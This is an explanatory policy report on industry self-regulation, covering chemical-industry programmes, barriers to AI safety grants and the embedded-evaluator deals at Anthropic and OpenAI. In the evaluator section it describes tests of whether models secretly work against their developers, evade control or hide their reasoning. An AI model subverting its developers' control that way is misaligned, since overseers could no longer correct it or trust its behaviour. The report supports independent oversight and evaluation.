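The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the program's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Each company chose its own targets and sent in an assessment of its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

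King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data cover 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. This prevents a large pesticide factory from looking badly managed just because it is large and makes pesticides.

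In 1990, 130 of these companies were in the programme. King and Lenox found that larger companies were more likely to be members, as were those that mostly made chemicals and those whose names or brands business students recognised. This fits Olson's argument, since such companies had the most to lose if the industry had a bad image. Members also tended to pollute more than other companies of their type and to operate in the more polluting branches of the industry, which supports the prediction that riskier companies join.

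The finding that Responsible Care's members were dirtier than other companies is weaker evidence that they joined for cover. Companies had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the trade association, which had existed in some form since 1872 and originally aimed to protect its members from harmful regulation. Dirty companies had more use for that protection, so they may have joined the association years before the programme began. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme after 1990, and no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, and so looked dirtier.

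Members did not improve faster than non-members after joining, and in King and Lenox's main comparison they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, but that method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half, so members were improving too. After 1990, however, non-members began improving faster and members did not, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

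Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that King and Lenox's main comparison could be wrong in either direction. The programme would look less effective than it was if the companies that joined found it hard to cut pollution, and more effective if they were going to cut pollution anyway. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a company joins as a whole, which let them predict membership from conditions at a company's other plants. Strict local rules at a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more likely to join, but they would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

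With data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they still found no average reduction in pollution that they could attribute to the programme. In several estimates, air pollution relative to plant size rose by 7–9% among members compared with similar non-members, and the increase was larger in the version of the study they later published. By comparing results with and without their correction, they also concluded that companies that had more trouble cutting pollution were more likely to join. This agrees with King and Lenox about who joined, but not necessarily about why, since such companies may have wanted to learn from better-run ones. An AI developer with a weak safety team could likewise join an evaluation pool because it needs help, and it would be hard to distinguish from one that wanted to deflect criticism.

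#### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 requires a factory to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. A factory may itself declare that it meets the standard, but ISO strongly encourages an outside audit. Certified factories must pass a new audit every year.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American factories regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had been certified by the end of 2001. They estimated what made a factory likely to join, including its past violations, emissions, size and number of inspections, and used those estimates to correct the comparison between certified and uncertified factories. Certification reduced the time a factory spent in violation of air pollution rules by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

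The uncorrected figures differ much less, with certified factories in violation 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore seems to depend on the correction, which could be wrong. The model implies that certified factories had unmeasured traits that would have led to more violations if they had not joined. If so, ISO 14001 attracted somewhat riskier factories and then improved them. Their higher initial risk would offset much of the improvement, which could explain why the uncorrected rates are so close.

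Factories with mixed compliance records were more likely to join than those with the best or worst records. A typical factory that had been in violation about half the time had a 1.8% chance of joining, compared with about 1% for factories that had always complied and for those that never had. An AI safety pool with the same pattern could roughly match the industry's average risk but still miss the most dangerous developers, which would be a serious gap if most of the risk came from one or two companies.

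In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with regulations. Results for other programmes vary. Potoski and Prakash cite one study in which companies in the EPA's 33/50 programme substantially cut their releases of the targeted chemicals, and another in which electricity companies that had promised to limit greenhouse gases cut carbon dioxide emissions no more than others did.

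### Do outside checks make the difference?

Outside audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash think audits stopped members from deliberately neglecting the standard, while the management system caught violations caused by ignorance. They call this a conjecture, because their data show only that certified factories did better. The two programmes also differed in other ways, and King and Lenox measured emissions while Potoski and Prakash measured violations.

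Changes to Responsible Care allow a better test of whether the absence of outside checks was the main problem. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered Lenox's research by saying the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also needed outside certification of their management systems. If the absence of outside checks had been the main problem, members should have improved relative to other companies after that date.

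*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect of third-party certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The accident result is weaker evidence because serious accidents are rare, so even a real improvement could be hard to detect. Still, the two studies are good evidence that adding outside certification to a weak programme may achieve little.

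The consequences of a bad audit may matter more to a company's decision to join. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), a working paper, describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 companies in the chemical, textile and paper industries. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to prove that the expulsions were responsible, but a company seeking protection from criticism would plausibly avoid a pool that might publicly expel it.

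A regulator can supply the threat instead. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The Institute twice passed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that they need clear and impartial evaluation, often by outsiders, and some way to change their rules. ISO 14001 doesn't fit this account perfectly, since Potoski and Prakash found no obvious system for punishing members that fall short. Its yearly audits may have been enough for factories that already faced government inspections. Factories that inspectors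 visited more often were also more likely to join.

For AI, these cases suggest that safer developers are more likely to join a pool if it publishes comparable results and can expel members. Riskier developers have more reason to join if membership improves their reputation without requiring them to prove anything. The voluntary pledges that developers have signed so far mostly resemble Responsible Care in its early years, when companies judged their own progress. Outside auditors could make the White House Accord stricter, though companies will face no legal penalty for ignoring the auditors' findings.

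King and Lenox's two measures of pollution also suggest a fairer way to compare AI developers. Frontier developers resemble companies in a dirty branch of the chemical industry, because their models can plausibly do the most damage. A pool of them could report more dangerous models than outsiders have, even if every member took more care than an outsider would with the same model. Finding out whether careless developers join would require comparing members and outsiders with similarly capable models. That is often impossible at the frontier, where nearly every developer may be a member.

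### What AI developers say about their reasons

In a passage quoted by BetaKit, the companies and governments that signed the Paris call say they did so because frontier models cross borders and no single actor "can solely manage all these risks". This argument for collective action applies equally to all developers, so it doesn't explain why some signed and others didn't. BetaKit gives no reasons for Google's and Meta's absence.

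More is known about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although most of it comes from unnamed sources. According to Stan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first favoured a plan for federal oversight, but it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. If these accounts are right, the companies did not start the project simply to keep the government out. They may still prefer to write the rules themselves rather than have a future government write them without their involvement.

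One person who had worked on matters related to the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such organisations solve the problems of governing AI, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to outside worries about risk. That is close to the idea that companies join to deflect criticism, but it is one unnamed person's opinion and includes no evidence about a particular company.

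Zuckerberg and Huang objected to a regulator with government backing, which doesn't explain why neither Meta nor Nvidia has given to the research funds. They still signed the White House Accord. Both men might see voluntary commitments as a good way to avoid compulsory ones, but their signatures are equally consistent with a sincere belief that voluntary commitments work better.

A developer's public explanation can't settle why it joined, because one that wanted protection from criticism would give the same explanation as one that wanted help reducing risk. Its conduct after evaluators find something embarrassing would be more informative. A developer that joined for protection should be more likely to leave or stop publishing than one that joined for help, which would have a reason to stay and fix the problem.

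## What does it cost to enter for the first time?

Researchers who apply to an AI safety fund may have to do several weeks of unpaid work for a one-in-ten or smaller chance of a grant. The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers that have a frontier model and published safety guidelines. Evaluators may need secure computers, lawyers and specialist staff before a developer will let them test an unreleased model. Those already in a pool have met most of these demands, so it is easier for them to stay than for equally good newcomers to get in.

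### How a one-off cost keeps newcomers out

Suppose a fund offers a grant that a research team values as much as 5,000 hours of its own work. Each team has a 10% chance of winning, and an application takes 300 hours. Teams that have never applied need another 300 hours to prepare, for example by registering an organisation and learning the fund's rules.

A 10% chance of 5,000 hours is worth 500 hours on average. A returning team spends 300 hours and so expects to gain 200. An equally good newcomer spends 600 and expects to lose 100, so only the returning team applies.

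The set-up cost can favour weaker teams over stronger ones. Returning teams break even with a 6% chance of winning (300 / 5,000), but newcomers need 12%. A returning team with a 7% chance therefore applies, while a newcomer with an 11% chance stays away. Reviewers cannot correct this by scoring fairly, because they never see the newcomer's proposal.

Newcomers may still apply if they expect to apply more than once. Over n rounds, a newcomer expects a net gain of n × (500 − 300) − 300 hours, which is a loss of 100 hours for one round and a gain of 100 for two. A fund that promises regular rounds should therefore attract newcomers that a single competition would deter. But a newcomer who enters two rounds has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of losing both, and a university can withstand those losses more easily than three people living on their savings.

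### What the Frontier Model Forum requires of developers

To join the Frontier Model Forum under the criteria it published in 2024, a developer must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It needs a safety review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, and it must take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

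The Forum may have changed some of these criteria since. In September 2026, it still charged members fees and used a definition of frontier models to decide who could join, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*.

Money is probably the smallest obstacle for a large developer. The Forum's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, lists $2 million in membership dues but not what each company paid. If the four founders split the dues equally and nobody else contributed, each paid $500,000, and three years at that rate would cost $1.5 million. That is a very small expense for Google, but a start-up might have to hire several fewer engineers to cover it.

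Having a good enough model is much harder. The Forum judges a candidate's model against others already in wide use, so the standard rises as better models come out. The published criteria cover admission but not what happens to members whose models later fall behind. If the Forum never reassesses its members, a company could stay in with an outdated model that would no longer qualify a newcomer.

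Risk guidelines and a review process are closer to a true first-entry requirement, because most of the work comes at the start. A careful developer would probably have both already and need to do little more. The requirements would be more work for a company that wants the Forum's good name without changing how it releases models. This is the best argument for keeping them, since they could reduce the kind of adverse selection that affected Responsible Care.

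How well the Forum's criteria keep out careless developers depends on how closely the Forum checks that companies meet them. A company has to show that a review could delay a release, which is easier than showing that one ever has. As with Responsible Care, a requirement to adopt good practices may not make members improve any faster than outsiders. If the criteria do keep careless developers out, the Forum's members will be more careful on average but less representative of the industry.

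The founders had an easier start than newcomers. They were already members when the Forum set up its application process, which it did in its first year, according to the tax filing. Each voting member appoints one director, so a newcomer has to apply to a body that its competitors oversee. A lower fee for small companies would make joining cheaper, but would not change who sits on the board or what counts as a frontier model.

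### What evaluators need before they can start

An evaluator's costs depend on what it wants to test. Anyone can pay to use most deployed models, but testing an unreleased one usually takes more preparation. The table separates mainly upfront costs from ongoing ones.

| Requirement | Mainly at first entry | In later evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Buying secure computers, vetting staff | Monitoring and updates |
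| Legal agreements | Negotiating confidentiality, liability and the right to publish | Changes for new models |
| Staff | Recruiting and training specialists | Salaries |
| Computing | Building the testing software | Paying for each test |
| Model access | Persuading a developer to grant it | Arranging access to each new model |

Public figures for most of these costs are scarce, but salaries give some idea of the competition for staff. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that professors of philosophy, political science and economics in the United States have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, depending on field. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The comparison is only a rough guide, since few evaluators hire philosophers or economists to test for cyberattacks. Hashim adds that access to the latest AI may attract outside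 experts even more than money does. An established evaluator that already works with unreleased models can offer recruits some of that access, while a new one has to hire without it.

Sharing the legal work would make entry cheaper. If three evaluators each sign a separate agreement with each of five developers, they need 15 agreements, and a fourth evaluator would need five more. If everyone instead signs one common agreement with a pool, they need eight signatures, and a fourth evaluator adds one more. The pool could also run a secure facility where approved evaluators test models, so small groups would not have to build their own. However, a break-in at the facility could expose several developers' models at once, and an evaluator that the pool rejected would lose access to all five developers.

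Developers have good reasons to keep some hurdles. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons may end up with dangerous instructions, so requiring secure storage reduces the risk of a leak. Requiring previous work with a frontier developer is harder to defend, because it excludes even the most competent newcomers. A practical test on a deployed model could show competence without requiring previous access.

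### How the AI funds have chosen researchers

The AI Safety Fund began without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the first grants would go to "solicited grantees", researchers the fund had invited, and promises open calls later. Others could register their interest through a form. Inviting people is quick, which suits a new fund, and it saves researchers from writing proposals that fail. But researchers without an invitation could not compete in that round, however much work they were willing to do.

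The fund's second round was open and drew more than 100 proposals. Eleven won, so the success rate was below 11%, close to the 10% in the invented example. The average grant was at least $450,000, enough for 5,000 hours of work at $90 an hour. But winners have to spend the money on the research they promised, so a grant may be worth less to them than its full amount.

The British government's Alignment Project was harder to get into. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. Most rejections came before the shortlist, and a shortlisted project had about a 59% chance of a grant.

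The rejected applicants at least did not have to write a full proposal. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the main statements in the first stage to 1,200 words: 500 on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to complete a full application with help from a research sponsor, an adviser the Institute assigned them. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications. The sponsor's help could matter a lot to newcomers, since experienced teams are more likely to have colleagues who know what funders want.

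A short first stage helps newcomers most if they can postpone the set-up work. Suppose the invented fund replaces its 300-hour application with a 50-hour first stage and a 250-hour full application. One in five applicants gets through to the full application, and half of those win, so the overall chance of winning is still 10%.

| Application process | Returning team's expected gain (hours) | Newcomer's expected gain (hours) |
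|---|---|---|
| One long application | 200 | −100 |
| Short first stage, with set-up before it | 400 | 100 |
| Short first stage, with set-up only if shortlisted | 400 | 340 |

In the last row, only one newcomer in five has to do the 300 hours of set-up, which averages 60 hours per newcomer. Even if newcomers have to set up first, they now expect to gain from applying. More teams would probably apply, which would lower everyone's chances, but the applicants would at least include newcomers.

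The Alignment Project let applicants postpone some requirements, but in the first stage they had to belong to an academic institution, a non-profit or a company and give its legal registration number. A researcher working alone would apparently have had to find or create an organisation first, although the guidance elsewhere mentions independent researchers. The Institute also asked for applicants' five most relevant research outputs and judged whether the team had the experience to succeed. It welcomed people who were new to alignment, but someone new to research would have struggled to meet these research requirements.

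Winning teams still needed savings, because the Institute planned to pay monthly in arrears and would consider an advance only in exceptional circumstances. On a £600,000 grant spread evenly over a year, a team would have to find £50,000 before its first payment. Paying for completed work protects public money if a project fails, but it favours organisations with cash in the bank. A modest set-up grant for shortlisted newcomers could help them without weakening the checks on their research. Successful teams could also receive computing credits, which make research cheaper but come too late to help with the application.

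Newcomers also cannot count on the second round that the organisers had expected to open in 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the Institute expected to run other academic grants.

### How much work do applications take?

The best evidence on how long applications take comes from academic science. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) studied researchers who applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. The 285 researchers had submitted 632 proposals, according to LabOnline's *Grant writing, a waste of time?* (2013). A new proposal took 38 working days on average, or about 300 hours, and a resubmitted one took 28 days. LabOnline's *Time to rework the funding cycle?* puts the total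 for all 3,727 proposals at about 550 years of work, and only 21% won funding.

The ten-day difference is only a rough guide to the extra time a first-time applicant needs, because an experienced researcher can also write a new proposal. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison from a survey of applicants to two British research councils. Those who had submitted one to three applications in the past three years spent a median of 21 days on their latest one, compared with 13 days for those who had submitted eight or more. More experienced applicants still spent less time when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether someone led the project. However, only 9% of the applicants in this part of the survey replied, and people who write quickly may apply more often.

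In both countries the difference is much smaller than the 300 hours in the invented example. Ten eight-hour days are 80 hours, and eight days at the British survey's seven hours a day are 56. If setting up took 80 hours, the newcomer would spend 380 hours in total, expect to gain 120, and apply. The extra work of entering for the first time may therefore matter little to a researcher whose university already has lawyers, accountants and a registration number. It could be much greater for a new organisation that has to arrange all of this itself, but neither study measured that.

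Failed applications still have some value. In the British survey, 85% of applicants said that applying had helped them find new collaborators, and 80% said it had improved their thinking. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found more modest benefits among American astronomers and psychologists. An average proposal took the lead applicant 116 hours and co-applicants another 55. Spending longer on a proposal did not make it more likely to succeed, but researchers who submitted more proposals won more money. That favours established teams if they can write proposals faster.

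Applicants bore 89% of the costs in the British study, and reviewers and panel members bore the rest. Many applicants wanted to submit only the scientific case at first, then provide other documents if it passed. The Alignment Project made an early decision of this kind, so about 700 applicants did not have to write a full proposal. If each proposal would have taken 15 working days, the median in the British survey, this saved applicants more than 10,000 working days in total.

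An extra application stage can also add work. Pollitt and colleagues cite estimates from New Zealand's Marsden Fund that three-quarters of the time spent writing proposals went into the first stage. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 on one with several stages. A first stage therefore has to be very short to save much time.

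Simplifying the forms may not be enough, either. After the Australian council removed some fields from its online form, applicants spent an estimated 614 working years on their proposals in 2014, up from 574 in 2012 (Medical Xpress, *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process*, 2015). The 2012 figure is a little higher than the earlier estimate of 550. These totals depend on how many people applied, so they are weak evidence about the time each application took.

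A smaller Australian scheme kept applications short. In the four rounds described in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants spent about seven days on average preparing a proposal and received a decision within six to eight weeks. The grants were small, with median budgets of A$60,000 to A$75,000, so a longer application might not have been worth the effort. Between the second and fourth rounds, the number of eligible new proposals fell from 74 to 20, while resubmissions fell only from 15 to 11. Other changes between rounds could explain the decline, but short applications did not guarantee a steady supply of newcomers.

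### Do early winners keep winning?

A first grant can make later ones easier to get, an advantage known as the Matthew effect. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied it by comparing applicants to a large academic funding programme who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost the same scores, so a large gap in their later funding is unlikely to reflect a difference in ability.

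The applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains that winners had more resources for further applications, while some losers stopped competing. The losers had already applied once, so making a first application easier might not have been enough to keep them in the competition.

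Bol questions whether funders should treat past grants as a sign of merit, and suggests that they encourage near-winners to apply for a follow-up grant or give smaller grants to more people (University of Amsterdam, 2018). For the Alignment Project, the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win would be the obvious people to invite back. They have already passed the first assessment and had the chance to work with a sponsor, so applying again should take them less time.

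Funders still have some reason to favour previous winners. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that previous winners may have an advantage partly because they are better researchers. A good record could also reassure a safety fund that a team can handle dangerous information. But an old grant might show only that the team was lucky once, and the fund could check a newcomer's security directly.

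Some applicants in the British survey proposed a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject unsuitable proposals and a random draw decides among the rest, because they thought the remaining proposals differ little in quality. This would remove the advantage of famous names in the final choice, but the applicants' support is not evidence that lotteries fund better research. A draw would save applicants no work if they all had to write a full proposal first. In the Alignment Project, a lottery among the 101 shortlisted proposals would not have helped the 700 or so that had already failed.

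Any lottery should come after checks on competence and security, since nobody should get access to dangerous material by luck. Among the teams that pass, only chance would separate the winners from the losers, so the fund could follow both groups to estimate what its grants had achieved.

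## Who picks the evaluators, and who pays them?

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the outside evaluators who would work inside them from autumn 2026, and agreed terms with each one separately. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, while another, the non-profit METR, takes no payment. The best evidence that such choices matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported far more honestly when a lottery assigned them to plants, a central fund paid them, and other people re-checked their measurements.

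Both companies acted on promises they made in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon afterwards promised them "employee-like access". The table shows what each evaluator got.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
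| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less access and freedom to publish than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in one large training run | No broad survey of other models or incidents |
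| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the most access of any evaluator in the table. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

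Anthropic doesn't give the six METR evaluators customer data, legally privileged information or details of how its models are built. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the design details, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question requires it. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the information they see.

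METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. That gives Anthropic a reason not to redact something merely because it is embarrassing.

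These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after publishing a trial review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

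Anthropic says a good evaluator of frontier models must have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement doesn't meet the last requirement. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

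A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that has never handled a developer's secrets. But an evaluator on trial has the most reason to soften its criticism, because the company that can block its report also decides whether to promote it from trial status. Anthropic could get most of the protection it wants by requiring approval only for confidential details, as it does with METR.

The companies and evaluators negotiated the terms until the last moment. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said this account didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text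 of reports.

### Anthropic's paid partnership with Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, four weeks before it announced METR's arrival. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area. Accenture describes its $1 billion more loosely, as an investment in AI safety. Neither figure is Accenture's fee for evaluating Anthropic, and both are expectations, so readers can infer little from them about how much testing will take place.

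Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants governments or pooled funds to pay evaluators eventually, as it proposed in June 2026, but pays Accenture itself because no such system exists yet. The partnership isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

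Accenture's wider business relationship with Anthropic is probably a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic (2025)). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt those sales as well as the evaluation contract. A pooled fund would remove the fee but leave the rest of the business relationship in place.

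Accenture does have advantages as an evaluator. It sees how companies use AI in practice, which a small research group may not, and Faculty has tested models for several leading developers. Accenture, with about $70 billion in revenue in its 2025 financial year, could also easily survive losing one evaluation contract, while a ten-person evaluator with one client could not. But the danger is greater if the people running the evaluation answer to managers who also sell Claude.

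### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. It presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for them, depending on "what each evaluation needs".

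Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess.

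OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

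OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An unlisted employee worried about a particular manager therefore couldn't discuss it in detail with Apollo without OpenAI knowing beforehand.

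METR's agreement is narrower in another way, as it covers only bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (in reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success). Within that run, METR can choose its own priorities and experiments. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and had also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

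Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both organizations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. This would be valuable because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

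Goodfire's job looks more like consulting. Its researchers will use their own software to study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although a company that may receive another offer has more to lose from publishing damaging findings than a non-profit does.

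#### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. Mother Jones also has a conflict of interest because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article correctly quotes the terms in Apollo's announcement.

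OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can request formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

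This answers the charge that the evaluators will see nothing important, but not the charge that OpenAI promised more, since making requests that OpenAI may refuse is different from having an employee's access. According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The agreements leave out this question, which only an insider can easily answer.

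OpenAI's treatment of its staff may also limit what evaluators learn. Some weeks before the agreements, it fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, employees who don't know exactly what the rules allow may say less than they could.

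### Three ways in which a developer selects

#### Whom it invites

Like the companies that sold the heart drugs, an AI developer can pick an evaluator whose methods are likely to find few problems. A developer that wanted reassuring results could invite a group that asks models questions and leave out one that watches how models behave during long tasks.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI chose lenient evaluators. METR and Apollo are among the best-known critics of developers' safety claims, and thezvi harshly criticises the terms of the OpenAI agreements but calls all four of OpenAI's choices good ones. Still, outsiders can judge only the evaluators that were chosen, because they don't know which others asked to take part and were turned down. A list of rejected evaluators, with the reasons, would help outsiders more than another assurance of independence.

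Someone inside the company who isn't one of its managers could choose the evaluator. Signal and Syntax's *AI Safety Verified* (2026), a short automated briefing, says that Anthropic changed its safety policy in April 2026 to give its independent governance body a bigger role in external review. How much this helps would depend on whether the body can choose an evaluator that managers don't want.

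#### What it lets them see

OpenAI's choice to show METR its largest training run is reasonable, because problems there may matter most, but it leaves METR with no direct evidence about smaller runs. If OpenAI monitors its largest run more closely than the others, METR's findings will be too optimistic about the others, even if METR makes no mistakes.

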